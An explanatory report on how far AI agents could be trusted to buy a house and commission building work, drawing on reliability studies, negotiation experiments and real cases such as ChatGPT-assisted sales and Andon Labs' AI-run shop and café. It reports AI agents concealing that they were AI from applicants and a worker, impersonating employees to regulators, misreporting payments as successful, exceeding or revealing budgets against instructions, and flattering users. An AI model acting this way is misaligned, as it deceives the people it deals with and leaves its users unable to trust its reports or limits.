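METR's main tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained and clearly specified, and a program can check the result. Much of a house purchase does not meet these conditions. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results were substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when it was checked automatically. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

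In Srivastava's tests, the time a task takes a person was also a poor guide to how reliably agents could do it. Placing a payment hold takes a person less than five minutes, but DeepSeek succeeded in only 36 percent of attempts and the two Qwen models never did. A buyer's agent may therefore fail at jobs she could do quickly herself.

The horizon has grown fast. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person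 about a work week, with the horizon doubling every 3.6 months.

The update also included work that requires judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding whether a property survey's findings are bad enough to withdraw from a purchase is probably more like these tasks than like fixing code, because no program can check the answer.

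Agents succeed less often in everyday work than the headline horizon suggests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

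In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in real work. He points out that automatically gradable tests favour clear-cut tasks over messy ones. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 percent success grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart predicted.

Naam's point about the current level of performance is convincing, and METR gives much the same warning about its own tasks. It is harder to tell how fast agents are improving. OpenAI's success rate on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months, but that is not the same measure as a lengthening horizon, and one company's estimates of its own research work cover a narrow range of tasks. The current level matters more to the buyer, who has to decide what to delegate this year.

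Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. These were also office tasks, so it remains uncertain how reliably agents would finish tasks involving property.

### Four parts of reliability

A success rate doesn't show how an agent fails. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took four questions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have to plan for failures. They tested 15 models on GAIA and on 26 tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 others in which earlier research had found errors.

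**Consistency** is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. For a task with success rate p, the consistency score is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Every model scored low, and smaller models often scored as well as larger ones or better. Agents chose similar kinds of actions each time but in a different order, which could matter in a property purchase, where the title check has to come before the payment.

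**Robustness** is how well the agent copes with small changes in its conditions. Most models handled failed tools and altered data formats well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the request. The hypothetical buyer might get a different result by asking for "nowhere that floods", which is less clear, than by asking for "no flood zone".

The third question, **predictability**, is whether the agent's confidence predicts its success. An agent is well *calibrated* if, for example, it succeeds on 80 percent of the tasks for which it reports 80 percent confidence. *Discrimination* is the separate ability to tell the tasks it will complete from those it will fail. An agent that reports 80 percent confidence on every task and succeeds on 80 percent of them is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination improved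 on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

**Severity** is how much harm a failure does. Rabanser and colleagues multiply the chance that an agent breaks a rule by the average harm when it does. The same calculation with money shows that an agent that fails less often can cost more. An agent that makes a $100 mistake in 10 percent of purchases costs an average of $10 per purchase, while one that loses a $9,000 deposit in 1 percent of purchases costs $90. Newer models broke fewer rules in the customer service tasks, but wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for all models.

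The researchers kept severity out of their overall score because an average can hide a rare disaster. That score rose only slightly over 24 months of new models, while accuracy rose much more. They used a single program to run the agents on each test and a language model to judge rule violations, so other set-ups might give different results. The newest models they tested date from mid-2026, before GPT-6 Astra.

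### One purchase that cannot be repeated

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working alone. A person working with an assistant can catch its failures before they take effect.

If an agent succeeded at 90 percent of house purchases, a company with 1,000 customers could expect about 100 failures, set money aside for them and improve the agent. A buyer has only one purchase, and she can't tell from the average whether it is a kind the agent handles well. METR reports that GPT-5, whose 50 percent horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. If house purchases divide in a similar way, the agent might reliably complete a simple purchase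 but almost never one where the house has a private well and a disputed driveway.

Running the agent five times on the buyer's own documents would help a little. If it reads the contract's withdrawal deadline as April 20 four times and April 30 once, she knows to check. If it gives April 20 all five times, it could be repeating the same mistake. She can test only the agent's reading and planning this way, not its negotiation.

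A company also can't easily prove that its agent is safe enough. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of purchases fail, it would need about 300 consecutive purchases without a failure, all similar to the buyer's own and handled by the same version of the agent. Some failures take years to come to light, and by then the company would probably have replaced the model several times.

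## How have AI systems done with real home sales and building work?

By late November 2026, there was no public account of an AI agent completing a house purchase, or commissioning a building or extension, on its own. People had sold houses on a chatbot's advice, bought one through a service that combines AI with a human broker, and let AI agents hire painters and other workers. Each of these cases covers only part of what the invented buyer wants.

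Most of the evidence comes from people with a stake in it, either owners describing their own sales or companies describing their own AI. A quick sale at a good price is also more newsworthy than a house that doesn't sell. These cases can therefore show what AI systems can do, but not how often they succeed.

### Robert Levine's sale in Florida

In early 2026, Robert Levine and his wife signed a contract to sell their house in Cooper City, Florida, for $954,800, after taking advice from ChatGPT throughout the process. The price was $100,000 more than brokers had estimated, according to *A man let ChatGPT sell his home* (Angelo, 2026).

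ChatGPT recommended an asking price, planned the marketing, suggested which walls to repaint and worked out when to hold viewings, but carried out none of this itself. Levine had to prompt it at every step, and he showed the house to 15 prospective buyers and hired his own lawyer. A third of the visitors applied to buy, which would make five. According to the headline of Angelo's article, the sale closed in five days, but the article describes only a signed contract. A sale can still collapse between contract and closing, for instance if the buyer's lender withdraws.

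The brokers Levine met had seemed unsure about the price, while ChatGPT assured him that he could ask for $100,000 more, though its confidence is weak evidence that the price was right. Dwell reported that other brokers later told the press the seller had probably missed out on more than $200,000 because of poor photographs and a low asking price. Brokers' valuations of the same house therefore ranged from about $855,000 before the sale to more than $1.15 million after it.

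Brokers have an interest in showing that owners need them. Levine has an interest too, since he runs a consulting firm that advises casinos and hotels on AI. Five applications from 15 visitors could mean that the price was too low or that many people wanted the house. An independent valuation would be better evidence than either side's figure.

### A journalist's sale in New York State

Stuart A. Thompson, a technology reporter at The New York Times, sold his three-bedroom house in the Hudson Valley without a broker of his own. His first-person account in The Indian Express is more detailed than the reports of Levine's sale and describes a mistake that could have cost him money. He mainly used Google's Gemini, at $7.99 a month, and a browser from the AI search company Perplexity, according to 智东西's *他，雇AI卖房，多赚61万* (2026), a Chinese summary of the story.

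The human brokers were not especially reliable either. Thompson had bought the house for about $520,000 four years earlier and guessed that it would now sell for $550,000. Most of the brokers he interviewed simply agreed, but one brokerage's pricing software valued it at less than he had paid, and another broker told him he would probably lose money.

Over three weeks he asked the chatbot hundreds of questions. It wrote the listing description, suggested photographers, put the pictures in order and explained the forms. He paid a service called Homecoin $200 to publish the listing in the database that brokers use. When brokers began asking for viewings, he told them to write instead of calling, pasted each message into the chatbot and pasted its answer back. One broker who had read his emails at first refused to believe he was an amateur.

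The mistake concerned the commission for the buyer's broker, which sellers have traditionally paid. Thompson expected to owe up to 3 percent. When he complained, the chatbot told him to state in the listing that he was offering 0 percent. A 2024 legal settlement prohibits that, and he could have faced a fine. He already knew this because Homecoin had warned him that it was a common error.

A separate company that had seen other sellers make the same mistake helped Thompson catch it. Asking the chatbot to check its own answer might not have worked. An AI agent with access to the listing form could have published the 0 percent figure before he saw it.

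By the Monday after the first viewings, Thompson had three offers, all well above the asking price. The chatbot picked the one most likely to go through, which was slightly below the highest, and he and his wife agreed. Thompson then thought of a permitted way to avoid the commission, which was to ask these buyers to pay their own broker's 2 percent. The chatbot supported the idea and the buyers accepted, saving him more than $12,000. He hired a lawyer for the closing.

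The house sold for $605,000, and Thompson estimates that using AI gained him more than $90,000. About $36,000 of that is the commission he would normally have paid two brokers, at 6 percent in total. The rest, roughly $55,000, is the difference between the sale price and his lower asking price. That part is hard to credit to the chatbot, because a seller can increase it just by asking for less. A firmer estimate of his gain is the $36,000 minus the listing fee, the lawyer's bill and the value of three weeks of his own work.

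Thompson acknowledges that a broker might have got him a higher price. He also writes about AI for a living, the local market was thriving, and the house had no unusual complications.

Selling is also easier for a chatbot than buying. Thompson already knew his house, but a buyer has to find one and discover what is wrong with it. All three of his bidders waived their right to an inspection and an appraisal, which made their offers more attractive to him and riskier for them. The invented buyer might have to compete with such bidders, and an AI agent focused on winning the house could advise her to waive the same rights. She would then lose the survey that lets her withdraw by April 20.

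### Homa's purchase in Florida

Homa's customer, the Tampa pharmacist, did complete a purchase, at $420,000, but with a human broker handling the offer and the negotiation.

In Real Estate News' *An AI-driven homebuying model is picking up steam* (2025), Homa's chief executive, Arman Javaherian, says the company launched in April 2025 with the idea of a fully AI-powered service for people buying homes on their own, without brokers. Its test in Florida showed that human brokers still added something, so Homa kept them and used software for the more tedious work. It completed its first sale in November.

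One reason for keeping a broker is financial and doesn't depend on what AI can do. Many sellers' contracts with their brokers let the broker keep the whole commission if the buyer has no broker. Homa provides the buyer with a broker, receives the buyer's side of the commission and refunds it minus a flat fee. The customer's saving therefore comes mainly from the refund. A human broker could offer the same refund without AI, although the software may make Homa's low fee possible.

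The pharmacist put his saving at about $10,500, which is exactly 2.5 percent of the price and probably leaves out Homa's fee. The fee was $1,195 in December 2025, and Javaherian later told FOX 26 Houston it was $2,000. Subtracting the higher fee would leave a saving of $8,500. Overpaying for the home by 3 percent would have cost him $12,600, so the saving alone doesn't show that he got a good deal.

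Johny Saephan, a landowner in Oregon, went further than these buyers and sellers by building an AI agent instead of asking a chatbot for advice. He wants to sell 5.76 acres near Gresham for $2.5 million. The agent was meant to create a website, research comparable sales and prepare a market analysis, according to OK! Magazine's *The Thai Billionaire Who Built an AI Agent* (2026), a promotional article. His broker is still involved, and the land had no buyer in late October.

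### Painters, a mural and a shop in San Francisco

The closest real case to an AI agent commissioning building work is a shop called Andon Market. Andon Labs, a startup that studies AI agents by letting them run real businesses, had previously tested them on vending machines. Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store* quotes the company as saying that running the machines had become too easy for the best models.

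Andon Labs signed a three-year lease for the shop and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, was told to open a store and make a profit (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*).

The space needed work before it could open, so Luna found painters on the review site Yelp and sent them an inquiry, according to Andon Labs' launch post, quoted in Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*. Luna then gave instructions by phone, paid for the work and left a review (bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report). It also commissioned a muralist (PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*). Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026),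 a Polish summary of New York Times reporting, says more broadly that Luna found contractors and ordered the renovation.

This is evidence that an AI agent can find tradespeople, explain a job to them and pay them. But Andon Labs handled the larger commitments, signing the lease at $7,500 a month and obtaining the permits.

Painting mistakes are also easy to see and fix, since anyone in the room can spot a missed patch and a second coat will cover it. Mistakes on the buyer's extension would be harder to see and fix, and the builder may ask for more money halfway through. The shop's fit-out probably also cost much less than the extension would, since bzh.life puts the whole venture's losses in its early weeks at only about $13,000.

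Luna also hired two shop workers after advertising the jobs and interviewing applicants by phone. Andon Labs formally employs them and, according to Fortune (2026), guarantees their pay so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone.

Luna didn't always tell applicants in interviews that it was an AI. One applicant apologised for not being able to see Luna's face and suggested that the camera was off. Luna then admitted that it was an AI and had no face. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* describes a pattern of Luna keeping quiet when it judged that the truth would hurt its chances of hiring someone. A builder might also want to know who is giving the instructions before agreeing to a $90,000 job.

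### What went wrong at the shop

Some of Luna's mistakes cost little. It kept ordering candles, and it bought 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff toilet, then put them on sale. Its scheduling errors were more serious. It assigned too few people to a busy weekend until the team talked it through, and mistakes in the rota closed the shop for several days. An agent managing the extension would have to get a surveyor, a builder and an inspector to the same place in the right order, which is a similar task with less room for error.

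In August, Luna's first dismissal of a worker revealed a problem with its memory. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months before but lost track of it. It gave warnings and arranged extra training but took no contractual action. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and then consider whether the worker was still suitable. An agent could lose track of the buyer's flood rule in the same way.

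Accounts differ on who carried out the dismissal. Stan reports that people at Andon Labs reviewed Luna's recommendation and carried it out. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, writes that Luna went through the dismissal process and informed the staff. Luna then too hastily recommended a replacement who had missed the first interview and might have lacked the right skills.

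It is also hard to tell how much of the shop Luna runs. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) called Luna effectively the chief executive. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name after 13 days, claims that the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input. Its examples are orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, and it also describes asking the "Board" for help when a checkout tool broke. But a model's description of its own work is weak evidence, because agents in the payment tests reported success after paying twice.

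Felix Carson, a shop employee, told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI, Luna, had a checklist, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). He sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check the back room because doing so would leave the sales floor unattended. He also called Luna a decent manager and praised its flexibility about time off.

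Carson said that Luna, which sees the shop through cameras, repeatedly mistook an electrical cover built into the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to remove it. This error matters more for building work than the candles do. Someone standing in the shop can see what the object is, but a contractor following an agent's written instructions might be less sure what the buyer wanted.

The shop has not made money. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported in April that Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders considered unlikely. By September, the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, and sales were far below the cost of running the AI model. An SFGate reporter who visited on a sunny weekday found no other customers. Many new shops with human managers also lose money, so Luna's specific mistakes are better evidence of its ability to handle a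 renovation than the loss is.

### The gym and the café

Before the shop opened, Andon Labs had given its office agent, Bengt, the smaller job of getting a gym assembled. By the company's account, Bengt found a worker online, who arrived by the end of the week. The agent phoned him with instructions, watched his progress through a camera, paid him about ten times the minimum wage and left a good review.

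Bengt didn't tell the worker that it was an AI or that it was watching him. He had guessed that it was an AI because the caller sounded like a bot, and he had no complaints when Andon Labs contacted him afterwards. The company said it would make sure workers were told next time. The job resembles a very small building contract, from finding the worker to paying for the result. But a gym comes with an assembly manual, and someone who puts a bench together wrongly can take it apart again.

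The company's café in Stockholm opened in mid-April 2026 under another agent, Mona, which handled almost everything except making and serving the coffee. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff pointed this out, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, according to the company's post, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. The agent knew a lot about food, but its plans didn't suit this kitchen. An agent ordering windows for an extension could similarly choose ones that don't suit the wall.

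More worryingly, Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. If the buyer's agent wrote to the permit office in the architect's name, it could put the application at risk, even if every technical detail were correct.

The same report gives the café's income for its first two weeks as 44,000 Swedish kronor, about $4,660. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reported that by early May total sales had passed $5,700, but less than $5,000 of the original budget remained. In November the café was still unprofitable, with fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in, according to Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026).

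Part of the decline seems to come from Mona's decision to stop ordering pastries and other fresh food after unsold pastries went to waste during the summer. This cut waste to almost nothing but lost the customers who wanted something to eat. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI* (2026), a Vietnamese report, describes an empty display case in November, with one packaged chocolate snack for sale and lunchtime customers walking out. By then, Andon Labs had moved Mona from Google's Gemini to an OpenAI model.

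The café also shows that early results can be misleading. Mona's sales looked healthy after two weeks. The reports on Levine and the Homa customer cover only the weeks around a transaction, and a bad purchase might not become apparent for years.

In September, Andon Labs announced Pion, a platform that will let other people hand a business to an AI agent with email, phone and banking tools. Pion is a research preview with a waiting list. Any results its users publish could provide more varied evidence than one company's experiments, especially if they include failures.

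### AI on construction projects

Professional builders have more specialised uses for AI than either Luna or Bengt demonstrates. Research on construction management covers several kinds of work that would matter to the buyer's extension:

- **Documents.** Software extracts deadlines and duties from contracts, answers questions about specifications and looks for conflicts between written requirements and drawings.
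- **Scheduling.** It estimates how long tasks will take, predicts delays and suggests a new order when a delivery is late.
- **Changes to the work.** It helps estimate what a change, such as a larger window, would do to the cost and the completion date.
- **Building models.** A building information model is a digital plan that stores data about each part, such as its size and material. Software can check it for clashes, such as a pipe that would run through a beam.

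Most of this helps a contractor's staff with one part of a project. It doesn't choose the contractor, judge whether the price is fair or decide for the homeowner whether finished work is good enough. A small home extension may not have a building model, only a few drawings and a written quote.

The word "agentic" is used as loosely for construction products as "agent" is elsewhere, so a product with that label may run a fixed workflow. Builders and homeowners also need to know whether the program can send an instruction or make a payment without a person involved. Srivastava's construction finance tests show that even preparing the paperwork for a payment can be unreliable.

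### The real cases, stage by stage

| Stage | What the AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a house | Homa's software searched listings | The buyer chose, and paid staff opened the houses |
| Setting a price | ChatGPT advised Levine, and Homa's software analysed prices | The owner or buyer decided, with a broker's review at Homa |
| Negotiating | A chatbot wrote Thompson's messages and compared his offers | Thompson sent every message; Homa's broker negotiated for its customer |
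| Contract and closing | Thompson's chatbot explained terms in the forms | Levine and Thompson each hired a lawyer; a broker helped Homa's customer |
| Finding workers | Luna found painters, a muralist and contractors; Bengt found someone to assemble the gym | The workers decided whether to take the job |
| Permits | Mona wrote to city regulators, sometimes in employees' names | Andon Labs obtained the permits for Luna's shop |
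| Directing the work | Luna gave instructions by phone; Bengt used a phone and a camera | The workers did the physical work |
| Paying for the work | Luna and Bengt paid | Andon Labs supplied the money |

The chatbots in Levine's and Thompson's sales dealt with very valuable property but had no power to act. Luna and Bengt could hire and pay people, but only for small jobs that someone could easily redo. Nobody has publicly given an AI agent both the tools to commit money and a purchase as large as a house. Success in one of these settings is therefore weak evidence of success in the other.

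Several stages of the invented buyer's plan do not appear in the table. In none of the cases did an AI agent arrange a mortgage, decide whether a survey's findings were bad enough to withdraw, hold back a stage payment for poor work or get a builder to repair a defect. These tasks require an agent to act on bad news, sometimes against the other party's wishes. The one comparable episode is Luna's handling of an employee's lateness, in which it put off the decision for months and needed a person to prompt it.

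The cases also had no control group. Nobody sold an identical house through a broker at the same time as Thompson, or gave a human manager the same $100,000 and an identical shop. A better test for building work would give the same small job, such as replacing a fence, to several AI agents and several people, and have an independent inspector judge the results without knowing who organised each job. The test would be fairly cheap to repeat, and a badly built fence does much less damage than a badly built extension.

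### What buyers say and what they do

The surveys mentioned earlier give a much bolder picture than the real cases. Han reported that 53 percent of prospective buyers were comfortable without any direct human involvement, but only 25 percent felt very comfortable closing on their own.

Much of the difference may come from whether the questions ask about single tasks or the whole purchase. In LendingTree's survey, 72 percent were comfortable using AI for at least one task, such as finding a good broker or asking for mortgage tips, according to Dwell. About half as many, 37 percent, would let it manage a whole purchase with little human input. Respondents could also say they were comfortable without having to choose a particular house, hand over bank details or decide who would pay if the agent missed a deadline.

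In the same survey, 36 percent of respondents thought that by 2036 AI would be able to do all or nearly all the work of buying or selling a home. Almost the same share would let AI manage their own purchase, so some of them may have had in mind a system that doesn't exist yet.

Buyers report more modest uses of AI. They use it to estimate what homes are worth and to compare mortgage offers, as LaForge describes. About a third of the youngest adult buyers say they use it for much of their research. These uses come early in a purchase, when buyers can check an answer and lose little by ignoring it.

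Thompson cites a figure that 91 percent of sellers use a broker, so Levine and Thompson were unusual in doing without one. The figure doesn't measure how much AI contributes to ordinary sales, because it excludes buyers and some of those sellers' brokers probably use AI themselves.

Homa comes closest to testing whether buyers will go without a human broker when given the choice. It began with a service meant to run on AI alone, took about seven months to complete its first sale and kept its human brokers. Commission rules partly explain why it kept them, so the decision isn't a clean measure of what buyers want. A clearer test would offer customers the same refund with or without a human broker and count how many chose to go without.

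## Does an AI agent keep to its user's interests and instructions?

The invented buyer wants her agent to pursue her goals, stay within what she has allowed, tell her the truth, and deal honestly with everyone else. These demands can conflict over a single question. Suppose she has offered $425,000 for a house but would pay up to $450,000, and the seller's broker asks the agent for her limit.

| Possible reply | What it does |
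|---|---|
| "She could go up to $450,000." | True, but it could cost her up to $25,000 |
| "She can't go above $430,000." | It may get her a lower price, but it is a lie |
| "She'll pay $455,000 if you accept today." | It may win the house, but she never allowed it |
| "I can't discuss her limit. Her offer is $425,000." | True, within her instructions, and it gives nothing away |

The last reply works because it keeps a secret without lying. That isn't always possible. If the broker asks whether a lender has approved her mortgage, and none has, declining to answer will probably reveal that, so an agent whose only goal is to win the house would lie.

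The limit can also conflict with what the buyer wants. If the perfect house costs $455,000, she might gladly pay the extra $5,000, but the agent should ask her instead of guessing. If it has accidentally revealed her limit to the broker, it should tell her at once so she can change her approach or withdraw. She learns most of what happens in the purchase from the agent's reports, so she can't correct a mistake they leave out.

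### Advice that pleases the person asking

Part of a model's training rewards answers that people like. In the usual process, described in *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025), developers first train the model on examples of good responses. Then a second program, often trained on human judgments, scores the model's answers, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. But people can like an answer without knowing whether it is right. For example, someone who rates advice on a house price rarely finds out what the house later sold for.

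Training can turn a slight taste for flattery into a strong habit. Suppose raters compare a flattering answer with a frank one and prefer the flattering one 55 percent of the time. A common formula converts such choices into scores:

P(flattering answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Here d is the gap between the two scores, about 0.20 for a 55 percent preference. Training then raises the model's scores, usually with a penalty of strength β for moving far from its original behaviour. If the original model gave the two answers equally often, the fully trained model favours flattery by odds of e^(d/β) to 1. With β at 0.1, the odds are about 7.4 to 1, so the model flatters 88 percent of the time, although raters preferred flattery only slightly. These numbers are invented, and developers can also reward frankness, but the example shows how training can amplify a small bias in the ratings.

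A real sale may have failed partly for this reason. Ryan Serhant, a New York broker and television personality, said a $50 million deal collapsed at the last minute after the buyer and seller both asked ChatGPT about the price. According to Dwell, ChatGPT told the seller to ask for more and told the buyer that the property was overpriced.

Flattery would explain this, but so would different prompts. The seller might have described the renovations and asked whether the price could go higher, while the buyer might have listed cheaper properties nearby and asked whether the price was too high. Few properties sell for $50 million, so there is little evidence to base an estimate on. The story is also only one broker's account of a deal he lost.

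The invented buyer could test her agent for this by giving it the same facts about a house three times, presenting herself as the buyer, then the seller, then neither, and asking each time what the house is worth. If the estimate changes with the role, the agent is responding to who is asking. This matters more for an agent than for a chatbot because an agent that agrees too readily that a house is a bargain may also skip the comparison with recent sales and draft the offer.

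### When two agents bargain

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on negotiation. In the experiments, AI agents bargained with each other over real products, including electronics, vehicles and real estate. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer's agent knew the budget. The researchers paired nine models in every combination, used 50 products, and gave the buyer's agent five budgets, from 20 percent below the wholesale cost to 20 percent above the retail price. The agents had up to 30 rounds to agree, and GPT-4o judged whether they had reached a deal.

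The buyer's agents had clear instructions to reject any deal over budget, but all nine models sometimes accepted one. The rate ranged from 0.36 percent for GPT-4o-mini to 11.76 percent for the small model Qwen2.5-7B. Models that bargained well didn't always follow the instruction. OpenAI's o3 was the best negotiator overall but accepted over-budget deals 2.73 percent of the time.

These rates come partly from deliberately hard conditions, since in two of the five settings the budget was at or below the seller's cost. No agent overspent when its budget was at or above the retail price. A spending limit in the payment software can block an over-budget deal.

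But such a limit can't stop the agent from paying too much within the budget. When the budget was 20 percent above the retail price, several models sometimes paid more than retail. In the conversations that Zhu and colleagues read, this often happened after the seller's agent asked what the budget was and the buyer's agent revealed it, despite being told not to unless necessary. The seller's agent then moved its price towards the budget, and the buyer's agent accepted. GPT-4.1, o4-mini, o3 and DeepSeek's two models never overpaid in this way.

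Agents with larger budgets also settled sooner. The average discount differed by nearly 9 percentage points between the budgets with the largest and smallest discounts. Part of that gap may exist because an agent whose budget is below the retail price can't make a permitted deal without a discount. But the researchers also saw agents with plenty of money accept the first price within their budget.

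The buyer's $450,000 budget is above the $438,000 asking price of a house like 12 Mill Lane, and agents gave away the most when the budget was higher than the asking price. She could give the agent a separate limit for each house, say $425,000, and have it ask her before offering more. The agent would then have a reason to bargain and no higher figure to reveal.

Some weaker agents had the opposite problem and kept haggling after the seller's agent had named its final price, until the 30 rounds ran out. In a real sale, the house might go to someone else in the meantime.

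#### The cost of having the weaker agent

Zhu and colleagues measured what a weaker model costs its user by comparing 39 negotiations that ended in a deal for every pairing of models they examined. With DeepSeek-R1 on both sides, the average price was about $1.42 million, so expensive properties must dominate the average. Buyers with a weaker model paid 1 to 2 percent more than that average, while sellers with a weaker model received 7 to 14 percent less.

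On a $432,000 house, 2 percent is $8,640, which would pay for a much better model many times over. But the invented buyer may lose more to a strong agent on the seller's side than she can gain by upgrading her own. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, switching the buyer's model changed the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points, whereas when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, switching the seller's model changed it by up to 14.9 points.

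The study leaves out much of what makes house negotiations difficult. Its agents argued only about price, while a real buyer might accept a higher price in return for a later closing date or a repaired roof. Houses also have no wholesale cost, so the researchers had GPT-4o estimate one. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may keep to a budget better. The difference between strong and weak agents seems more likely to last, because sellers will have access to newer models too.

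### Which houses the agent picks

Before it bargains, a buyer's agent makes an important choice about which few listings to pursue. One risk is *position bias*, a tendency to choose an item because of where it appears on the page.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) introduces ACES, a mock online shop for detecting such biases. A model that can read both images and text shops there, while the researchers control everything it sees. They randomly vary parts of the page and measure how the model's choices change. They don't mark the choices as right or wrong, because shoppers can reasonably want different things.

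The same method would work for houses. Suppose a program shows an agent the same eight listings many times in random order, and the agent picks 12 Mill Lane 30 percent of the time when it comes first and 10 percent when it comes last. The house and the buyer haven't changed, so the 20-point difference is the effect of position. A developer could run this test cheaply on stored listings. Each model would need its own test, since the study also finds that choices depend on the model. Until a model has been tested, the buyer's program can shuffle the listings, run the search several times and keep the houses that the agent picks regardless of order.

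*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* also predicts that sellers will use AI agents to tailor listings to what buyers' agents respond to. Such a listing could mislead a buyer's agent without containing a lie or a hidden instruction. For example, a seller whose house is in flood zone A could truthfully begin the description with "not in flood zone AE". Both zones are high-risk, but an agent that reads quickly might count the statement in the house's favour.

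*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) provides a simulated market in which agents for customers and businesses search, ask questions, sometimes negotiate, and complete transactions. Researchers can use it to study what an agent loses by talking to the wrong seller, which bargaining tests with one buyer and one seller can't show. It uses invented customers and businesses to measure how much the two sides gain from the market and how easily agents fall for manipulation. The code is public, and other researchers can add different kinds of market.

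The agent's search could easily matter more to the hypothetical buyer than its bargaining. If the agent talks one seller down by 2 percent but never contacts the owner of a similar house listed for 5 percent less, it has done her little good.

### Who else the agent works for

The company that provides the agent may earn money from the other side of the deal. Riedl and Desai give the example of a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and $450 but buys the more expensive one because its provider has an arrangement with that seller. The purchase meets every condition the user set, so she gets no sign that she overpaid by $25.

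A house purchase creates more chances for this:

- **Commission.** If the provider receives 2.5 percent of the price, an extra $10,000 costs the buyer $10,000 and earns the provider $250. The bigger problem is that the provider may earn nothing unless the sale closes. It then has a reason to play down a worrying survey.
- **Referral fees.** A lender might pay the provider for each new borrower. On a $350,000 loan, a rate that is a quarter of a percentage point higher costs the buyer about $875 in the first year alone.
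- **Advertising.** A seller might pay to appear at the top of the results. Even if the provider never tells the agent to favour advertisers, position bias could have the same effect.
- **Both sides.** The same company might provide the seller's agent. It would then hold both the buyer's highest price and the seller's lowest.

A problem like the last one can arise without any arrangement, because many people use the same model. Hillary Kolos, a broker in upstate New York, received two offers on one house from buyers without brokers. Both were about 5 percent below the asking price and used much the same wording. When Kolos posed as a buyer and asked ChatGPT for help with an offer, it suggested about the same amount in very similar language, Dwell reports. A seller could do the same to learn roughly what the opening offer will be.

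The sellers accepted one of the two offers, but the buyer withdrew after the inspection and lost the $1,000 spent on it. Kolos thinks a broker could have explained that the defects were fairly routine. Kolos is a broker and may be biased about the value of brokers, but the identical offers are harder to dismiss.

Human brokers face the same temptations. A buyer's broker also usually earns more if the price is higher, and nothing if the sale fails. The main difference is that the broker may owe the buyer a *duty of loyalty*, which requires an agent in the legal sense to act for the benefit of the person they represent and not to profit secretly from the position. Riedl and Desai give the example of someone who has $10,000 to buy 100 widgets for a client and finds them for $9,000. The buyer can't bill the client $10,000 and keep the difference.

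A broker's duty of loyalty depends on the state and the contract. Many US states allow one broker to represent both sides if both agree, and some allow brokers to handle a sale without owing either side full loyalty. The duty doesn't prevent every abuse, but it gives the buyer a claim against a person who can lose money or a license. Software can't be punished, and Riedl and Desai leave open whether the company behind it would be liable for the software's disloyalty.

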